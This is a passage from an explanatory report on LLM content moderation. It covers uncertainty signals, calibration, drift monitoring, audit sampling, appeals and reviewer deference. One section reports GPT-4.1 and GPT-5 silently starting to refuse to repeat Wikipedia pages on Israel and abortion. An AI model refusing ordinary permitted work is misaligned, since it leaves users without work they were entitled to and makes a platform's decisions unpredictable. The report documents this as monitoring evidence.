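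In over 90% of comparisons, asking the model for a percentage worked better than counting its answers across ten repeated runs. This is partly because the prompt in the repeated runs was for the label most people would choose. If a model correctly predicts that 60% of people would flag a post, it should answer "violation" all ten times. Agreement among repeated answers is therefore a poor measure of agreement among raters.

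Adding examples to the prompt usually improved predictions for Gab but made them worse for people's preferences between chatbot answers. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four open LLMs on hate speech and offensive language and found that prompts with examples often failed to capture the full range of human judgments. A platform would have to test its examples on posts that several of its own reviewers have labelled.

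### Finding contested comments with sub-questions

Yadav also tested whether the commercial model from the review-cost comparison is least confident about the comments people disagree on. Yadav calls the model System One to keep it anonymous, and it costs $0.000025 per comment. The test used 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a collection from news sites that records what share of raters called each comment toxic. Yadav chose many comments with mixed ratings and added a random sample of about 25,000.

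Each request contained ten yes/no questions. One asked whether the comment was toxic, and six asked about severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, identity attacks and sexual content. The other three asked about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person. The model's raw confidence is the distance of its main answer from 0.50. The sub-question spread is the average entropy of the six answers about types of toxicity:

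$$\text{spread}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6}H(q_j)$$

Here $q_j$ is the probability of "yes" to question *j*, and *H* is the entropy of a yes/no answer. Despite its name, the spread measures how uncertain the individual answers are on average, not how much they differ from one another. Six answers of 0.50 give the maximum of 1 bit, while three of 0.99 and three of 0.01 give only 0.08 bits.

Yadav counted the quarter of comments with the most disagreement as contested. Raw confidence identified them with an AUROC of 0.46, no better than chance, while the spread reached 0.75. For example, the model gave "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" a 0.96 probability of being toxic, but only 59% of raters agreed. The model was less certain in its answers about types of toxicity, so the comment could be identified from the spread. The confidence of a simple word-based classifier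 trained on the same collection reached 0.70, so the spread was only modestly better than an older method.

The content of the sub-questions mattered more than their number. The three questions about sarcasm, coded language and targets gave an AUROC of only 0.52. All 20 sets of three toxicity questions did better, with an average of 0.72. This is surprising, since sarcasm and coded language are obvious reasons for people to disagree. Yadav's explanation is that sub-questions help only when they match what divides the raters. The six toxicity questions are based on the dataset's own categories, so a platform would have to find equivalents for each of its rules.

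### Why the order reverses for cost

Raw confidence was better than the spread for lowering costs, with an average cost of 0.504 compared with 0.542. The spread was hardly better than random order because reviewing an evenly split comment barely lowers the cost.

Ranking comments by raw confidence came out ahead by coincidence. Because the model was poorly calibrated, the comments it was least confident about fell near the threshold between leaving a comment up and removing it. When Yadav recalibrated the scores and ranked comments by their distance from that threshold, the average cost was the same. With a different model or set of costs, the least confident comments might not fall near the threshold.

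Yadav tried 15 combinations of penalties. Raw confidence did better than the spread in all 12 where a miss was penalized at least three times as heavily as a false alarm, and worse in the three where it was penalized twice as heavily. With the twofold penalty, the threshold rises from one in six to one in three, closer to the even split where disagreement is greatest.

### How far Yadav's result holds

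The spread's advantage disappeared on a second dataset of 7,599 comments from another platform, labelled for hate speech. The model still classified them fairly well, but the spread's AUROC for predicting disagreement was 0.52. Yadav thinks the toxicity questions didn't match what people disagree about in hate speech. That is plausible, but Yadav didn't test it with questions written for hate speech.

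The advantage also shrank on a set of 435 Civil Comments that Yadav used to compare models. The spread scored 0.61 on this set, and System One's raw confidence scored 0.56. For gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose LLM, the figures were 0.66 and 0.58. Perspective did better with its own confidence (0.75) than with the spread (0.68), and so did two versions of Detoxify, another toxicity classifier. Perspective and one version of Detoxify had Civil Comments in their training data, so they may have learned what its raters disagree about.

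Yadav also ran five guard models on the same comments. Their AUROC for separating toxic from non-toxic comments ranged from 0.57 for Llama Guard 3 to 0.83 for the smaller ShieldGemma, compared with 0.79 for System One. Each guard used its own safety policy, which may allow rudeness that the raters called toxic, so some of the guards' apparent errors could be correct under those policies. Yadav doesn't report whether the guards' scores correlate with human disagreement, and the spread can't be calculated for a guard because it requires several answers and a guard gives only one.

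The comparison with 14 frontier LLMs used only 56 comments. System One had an AUROC of 0.83, while the LLMs ranged from 0.84 to 0.91, and only GPT-5.6 Sol was significantly better. With so few comments, the test can't show that the other 13 are only as good as System One. It also measured only accuracy and calibration, so no figures support Yadav's claim that the strongest LLMs don't need sub-questions. Yadav is the study's only author and plans to release the recorded outputs. That would let others check the analysis, but they couldn't repeat the test on the product without knowing its name.

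### Why ambiguity weakens uncertainty scores

Research on factual questions suggests that the problem is wider than one model. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, divide a model's total uncertainty into two parts:

$$\text{total}=H(p^*)+\text{KL}(p^*\parallel p)$$

Here $p^*$ is the true distribution of answers and *p* is the model's. The entropy $H(p^*)$ measures how ambiguous the question is. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. If a question has one right answer, the entropy is zero, so an uncertain model must be partly wrong. When people disagree about the answer, a good model's distribution should reflect that division.

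Suppose the model gives the comment about rats a 0.667 probability of being a violation. Its error is zero if two-thirds of raters call the comment a violation, and 1.58 bits if every rater considers it harmless. The model's output is the same in both cases, and Tomov and colleagues prove that no calculation on that output alone can tell the two apart.

Tomov and colleagues tested semantic entropy and other methods on six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. On trivia with single answers, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 at ranking the models' errors, where 0.5 is guessing. On two sets of questions with several valid answers, its scores fell to 0.52 to 0.59 and 0.57 to 0.67. Probes on internal states did little better on those sets. One weakness is that the researchers estimated the true distributions from how often facts appear in Wikipedia. A model that always named oxygen as part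 of the fire triangle would count as badly wrong for never naming heat or fuel.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, separated questions with several valid answers from questions that leave out necessary information. They wrote 539 questions in three versions each, then tested 16 methods on five models. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.64 on questions with one answer and 0.43 on all three versions combined.

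The methods overstated uncertainty when several answers were valid, because the models spread their probability among those answers. When information was missing, the models usually picked one interpretation and answered confidently, so the methods understated uncertainty. A moderation model that sees the comment about rats without its photograph could likewise interpret the rats as rodents and report high confidence.

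Neither study tested moderation, and Goloburda and colleagues left out reasoning models. Moderation also differs from trivia because a platform has to either leave a post up or remove it, so it can't treat both decisions as equally acceptable. Tomov and colleagues' proof doesn't rule out Yadav's spread, which uses answers to extra questions. But Yadav compared the spread only with human disagreement, so the spread may not distinguish disagreement from the model's own mistakes.

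### Which queue each signal should feed

Platforms should fill the ordinary review queue with the posts that have the highest decision risk, calculated from recalibrated probabilities. Existing rules already cover these posts, so reviewers only have to apply them, and the ranking directs reviewers to the posts where an automatic mistake would do the most harm.

Platforms should send posts with high predicted disagreement to a smaller queue for policy specialists and people who know the community concerned. The best-supported way to predict disagreement is to train a small model on posts that several reviewers have labelled. The sub-question spread is easier to set up, but a platform should use it only if it finds contested posts in the platform's own data. Platforms shouldn't use raw confidence to choose posts for this queue, because Yadav's results suggest that doing so could keep satire,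 reclaimed slurs and coded language from reaching human reviewers.

Specialists can't review every contested post. If each case takes ten minutes, a specialist decides 48 a day, while an ordinary reviewer checks 1,440 posts. The platform should therefore send them cases that represent many similar posts or have a large audience, and add each ruling to the moderator's policy as an example.

Software should try to fetch any missing evidence before a post goes to either queue. The pipeline should check for attachments itself, because models often fail to detect that something is missing. If the photograph under the comment about rats shows the family, the post should go to the specialists, because an ordinary reviewer would have to guess whether the rule covers newcomers. This applies even if the post's decision risk would also put it in the ordinary queue.

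## Keeping the estimate valid after launch

A tested score and threshold stay reliable only while the posts, the policy and the model resemble those in the test. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes two checks for such changes. Pinterest reruns an LLM labeller on a fixed set of expert-labelled items and also tests it on newly labelled items. If results on the fixed set change, the cause is technical, such as a software bug or a new model version. If the labeller does worse only on the new items, the content has probably changed. Pinterest uses this LLM to measure how common violations are, not to remove posts, but the same checks would work for an LLM moderator.

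### New slang and sudden events

*Hatevolution* (2025) tested language models on hate speech from 2017 to 2022. Most got worse at detecting hateful text over that period and better at recognizing harmless text. The paper attributes this to models relying on older meanings of words and missing newer ones, such as "gammon" used as an insult rather than to mean ham. A model can make these mistakes with high confidence, so a chart of its confidence scores may look the same as before. Testing it on newly labelled posts would show the rise in misses.

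An event such as a riot or an election can also make violations more common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, warns that calibration gets worse faster than accuracy when the data changes. Suppose violations rise from 1% to 5% of posts but otherwise look the same. The odds that any given post is a violation are then about 5.2 times as high, so a post with a score of 0.09 has a 0.34 probability of being a violation. Under Yadav's costs, the platform would leave that post up when it should go to a reviewer. A monitor would show more high scores than usual, and human checks would find more violations at every score. Once engineers have estimated the new prevalence from a random sample, they can correct the scores without retraining the model.

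Users also change how they write once they learn what gets removed. Monitoring would then show more misses in new posts but no change on the fixed set.

### Policy edits

A policy edit changes the right answer for some posts while the posts and the model stay the same. The model's scores may therefore not change, so a monitor has to compare decisions with new labels. At Pinterest, experts relabel the fixed set under the new policy. Comparing the old and new labels shows which items the edit affects, and staff then test every human team and LLM prompt against the new labels.

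*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested image guard models on the same images under different policies. Existing models often recognized risky content but didn't reliably follow the changed policy. A model with this fault could keep removing images that the platform now allows.

An overall test against the new labels seems insufficient to detect such failures when an edit is small, though Tian and colleagues consider it enough. If an edit changes the right answer for 40 of 1,000 items, a moderator that ignores the edit loses only four percentage points of accuracy. The platform should report accuracy on those 40 items separately. If the edit extends a rule to protect newcomers to a street, they would include comments like "The rats are back on our street".

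### Model updates

A provider can change a model without telling its customers. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, regularly asked several LLMs to repeat Wikipedia pages and recorded which pages they refused. Without any announcement from OpenAI, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025, and GPT-5's rate for pages on abortion rose from 0% to 20% in early September.

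The page counts were small, and GPT-5's rise came from only two pages. A single run can also be misleading. GPT-4.1 had not previously refused a page on anti-abortion movements, but it refused 75 times in 100 more runs by Dai and colleagues. A platform should therefore run the borderline items in its fixed set repeatedly. Repeating a page is a different task from labelling a post, but a moderator that refuses gives no decision, and an update that changes refusals could also change scores.

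*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tested how changing the model version affects decisions made with a fixed threshold, using LLMs that grade text rather than moderate it. With the threshold unchanged, the old and new versions agreed on 87.9% of decisions to accept an item. Recalibration raised this to 90.9%. This suggests that recalibration only partly restores agreement, but the test had only 48 items and the paper calls the result underpowered.

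The simplest protection is to pin the model by requesting one fixed version. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pinterest does this where it can and tests every new model against expert labels before using it. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 percentage points fewer violations than a single human reviewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4 points more. A platform that switched between them without a new test could make large errors in either direction.

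Some providers make it difficult to pin a model version. Of five commercial moderation services compared in *Lost in Moderation* (2025), only Google's Natural Language API documented its model version. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) describes how Google retrained Perspective silently, with no changelog and no way to keep the old version. Kath and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Perspective's scores changed enough over time to alter the ranking of the models it was used to evaluate.

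### Errors that nobody checks

Reviewers label every post the platform escalates. Nobody labels the posts it handles automatically, unless a user complains or the platform runs an audit.

Suppose an LLM moderator handles 10,000 posts. It decides 9,000 itself and gets 90 of them wrong, and it would have been wrong on 200 of the 1,000 it escalates to human reviewers. Then a new slang word triples the errors in its automated decisions to 270. Its error rate on the escalated posts is still 20%, so reviewers can't detect the increase from their labels.

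Recalibrating on those labels can make calibration worse. Suppose the escalated decisions have a confidence of 0.60 and are right 80% of the time. Temperature scaling fitted to them would raise 0.60 to 0.80, but also 0.95 to 0.99996. If decisions at 0.95 are right only 90% of the time, that score was already too high, and recalibrating moves it further from the true accuracy.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that human annotators found 27 harmful posts in a random sample from the social network Bluesky, only six of which its moderation service had labelled. Every post in the sample that the service had labelled was harmful, so checking labelled posts alone would have found no errors. Because the sample contained only 27 harmful posts, the share the service catches could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 42%.

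Appeals reveal some wrongful removals, but users don't appeal every mistake. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, propose treating successful appeals as a minimum count of wrongful removals. If a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals, at least 4.7% were wrong, regardless of who chose to appeal. A platform with a 3% limit would have exceeded it. Some reversals may be goodwill gestures or mistakes, but the platform could be within its limit only if more than 36% of them were. Similarly, the posts a platform removes after user reports give a minimum number of missed violations.

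The paper is purely theoretical, and its three authors work at Meta. But there are enough appeals to be useful. The paper cites European Commission figures showing that users contested about 165 million moderation decisions over two years and that platforms reversed about 30% of them.

A low count of successful appeals proves very little. Users may not know they can appeal, and a platform can lower the count by rejecting more appeals. If only 2% of removals are open to appeal, appeals cannot show that more than 2% were wrong. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that only sampling can measure errors among the decisions nobody contests.

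### Auditing a random sample

If 0.1% of the posts a platform leaves up are harmful, a random sample of 3,000 will contain three of them on average. If reviewers find exactly three, the 95% confidence interval for the harmful share runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%. For a platform that leaves up ten million posts a day, that is about 2,000 to 29,000 harmful posts daily.

Such an audit can easily miss a serious deterioration. If the true rate doubled, the next sample would contain six harmful posts on average. A count of six gives an interval of 0.07% to 0.43% for the rate, which still includes the old rate.

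The platform can get a narrower interval from the same number of labels by checking more posts near the threshold, where misses are more common. Suppose it leaves up a million posts, of which 1,000 are harmful:

| | Posts left up | Harmful | Posts checked | Weight of each checked post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 50,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 50 |
| All others | 950,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 475 |

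The weight is the number of posts that each checked post represents. If reviewers find 16 harmful posts near the threshold and one elsewhere, the estimate is 16 × 50 + 1 × 475 = 1,275 harmful posts, or about 0.13%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 17 out of 3,000, or 0.57%.

The standard error falls from 0.058 percentage points with simple random sampling to 0.037, so the interval is about a third narrower. A simple random sample would need about 7,400 posts to match that precision. But the estimate is still sensitive to confident mistakes, since each additional one found in the sample adds 475 to the estimated total. The platform can't save labels by skipping the posts its model is confident about, because it would again be checking only those its model is uncertain about.

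Pinterest uses a more elaborate version to estimate the share of views that go to violating content. It samples items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, then reweights the results. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, adding the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%. In production, it raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Sampling too heavily by risk widened the interval, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. In the most extreme setting, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with moderate weighting.

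The method also works well with an outdated risk score. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a severe decline in the score's quality, the interval widened by 63% but the estimate stayed accurate. Reweighting depends only on knowing each item's chance of selection, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

Using an LLM to label the sample saves money but introduces errors. If 0.1% of items are violations and the LLM wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, about half of its flags are false. People should therefore check the flagged items and a random share of the rest. Without these checks, an LLM that misreads the policy in the same way as the moderator would confirm the moderator's mistakes.

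*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a deployed system that checks automatically accepted labels at the same rate as human labels. It uses these labels to train other models and measure how common problems are, not to remove videos directly. For a moderator that does remove videos directly, checking at an equal rate is a sensible minimum.

### Delay and mistakes among reviewers

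Suppose ten reviewers can check 14,400 posts a day and normally receive 14,000. A crisis raises the number they receive to 20,000 a day for three days, which leaves a backlog of 16,800 posts. Once traffic returns to normal, the reviewers have time for only 400 extra posts a day, so they need six weeks to clear the backlog. During that time, harmful posts may stay up, and the labels needed for recalibration arrive late.

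In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) design a rule that escalates a post only if the expected harm of deciding automatically exceeds the delay the post would cause for others, estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. They prove that if a model alone or people alone make every decision, the average loss can grow in proportion to how long posts stay in view. With their rule, the limit on the average loss grows only with the square root of that time.

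Lykouris and Weng's system also escalates some posts to reviewers mainly because the labels would improve later decisions. This reduces the missing-label problem, and it takes little time from urgent cases because at most one such post waits in the queue at a time. But they assume that reviewers are always right.

Pinterest's data shows that single reviewers make mistakes. Compared with a single reviewer, a majority of three found 3.3 percentage points more of the violations in one policy area and 2.8 points more in another. It also wrongly flagged harmless items less often, by 1.9 and 1.3 points. For adult content, Tian and colleagues report that the share of violations found rose by 4.0 points. A single reviewer must therefore miss at least 3.3% of violations in the first policy area and 4.0% in the adult content test. Pinterest keeps the absolute error rates confidential, but they are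 probably higher on escalated posts, judging by Jung and colleagues' results.

Reviewers' accuracy also changes during a shift. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of bias in moderation, cites research showing that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgment. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses 24,783 labelled tweets to study systems that adjust to such changes. The dataset doesn't record how annotators' accuracy changed over time, so the paper simulates reviewers who improve as they settle in and then tire. A platform could measure the real pattern by mixing posts with known answers into the queue and recording when in the shift each reviewer sees them.

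Showing reviewers the model's decision can introduce another error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when corrections took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. The participants weren't professional moderators, but a moderator with 20 seconds per post has a similar reason to accept the model's decision.

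Deference also makes the error estimate too low. If a model is wrong on 10% of posts and reviewers accept 30% of its mistakes, the audit will measure an error rate of 7%. Auditors should therefore label posts without seeing the model's decision. The platform can measure deference in the ordinary queue by hiding the decision from a random half of reviewers and comparing how often each half disagrees with the model.

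### Unequal errors under one threshold

A single threshold can produce very different error rates across groups. For example, Du and colleagues' English thresholds doubled the error rate in Tamil.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier evidence that harmful-content detectors disproportionately flag text resembling African American English, even when the writer's race isn't stated. It also reports that the dialect makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. Models therefore have few examples from which to learn what its expressions mean.

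*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audited how LLMs moderate reclaimed slurs and discusses suppression at a rate of 100%. It concludes that the errors fall disproportionately on Black users. If a model gives reclaimed and hostile uses the same high score, no threshold can separate them. Results also varied widely between models, and a good overall benchmark result did not guarantee good performance on reclaimed slurs. WildGuard had the best balance of errors among the guard models in Hu's tests, but it was the weakest of the moderation-specific models in this audit.

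Such differences barely change the average when one group is small. If a platform removes 95,000 posts in standard English with a 5% error rate and 5,000 in a dialect with a 20% error rate, the overall error rate is only 5.75%.

The platform needs about 430 labeled removals from each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 10% one. If 2% of removals are in Tamil, a random audit of 3,000 would include only about 60 Tamil posts, so the platform has to sample Tamil separately. It can then set a stricter threshold for Tamil. This is harder for dialects because software has to guess a post's dialect and may guess wrong for the same posts that the moderator misreads.

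### What to record for each decision

An auditor can repeat these checks only if the platform saved the details of each decision at the time. The table uses invented values to show what a record for the comment about rats might contain.

| Record | Example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Moderator 3.1, reasoning off | Whether errors began with an update |
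| Policy and prompt version | Harassment policy 12 | Whether the decision was right under the rule in force |
| Score, before and after correction | 0.667 and 0.16 | Whether the scores are calibrated |
| Threshold | Review from 0.10 to 0.50 | Whether the system followed its own rule, and what another threshold would have done |
| Chance of human review | 100%, because the system escalated it | How much weight its label should have in an error estimate |
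| Action | Reviewer removed it | How often reviewers and the model disagree |
| Appeal result and reason | Restored after the author supplied the photograph | Whether the reversal counts as an error |

Agarwal and colleagues would also record the model and policy versions used at the second review, because a reversal under a new policy doesn't show that the first decision was wrong. They would assign each reversal to the period when the platform removed the post, not when the appeal succeeded. Otherwise, many successful appeals of old removals could make a new model look inaccurate.

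The reason for a reversal matters as much as the result. The person who posted the comment about rats won the appeal with a photograph the reviewer had never seen, so Agarwal and colleagues would not count this reversal as a wrongful removal. Anyone working from a log that recorded only "restored" would count it by mistake.
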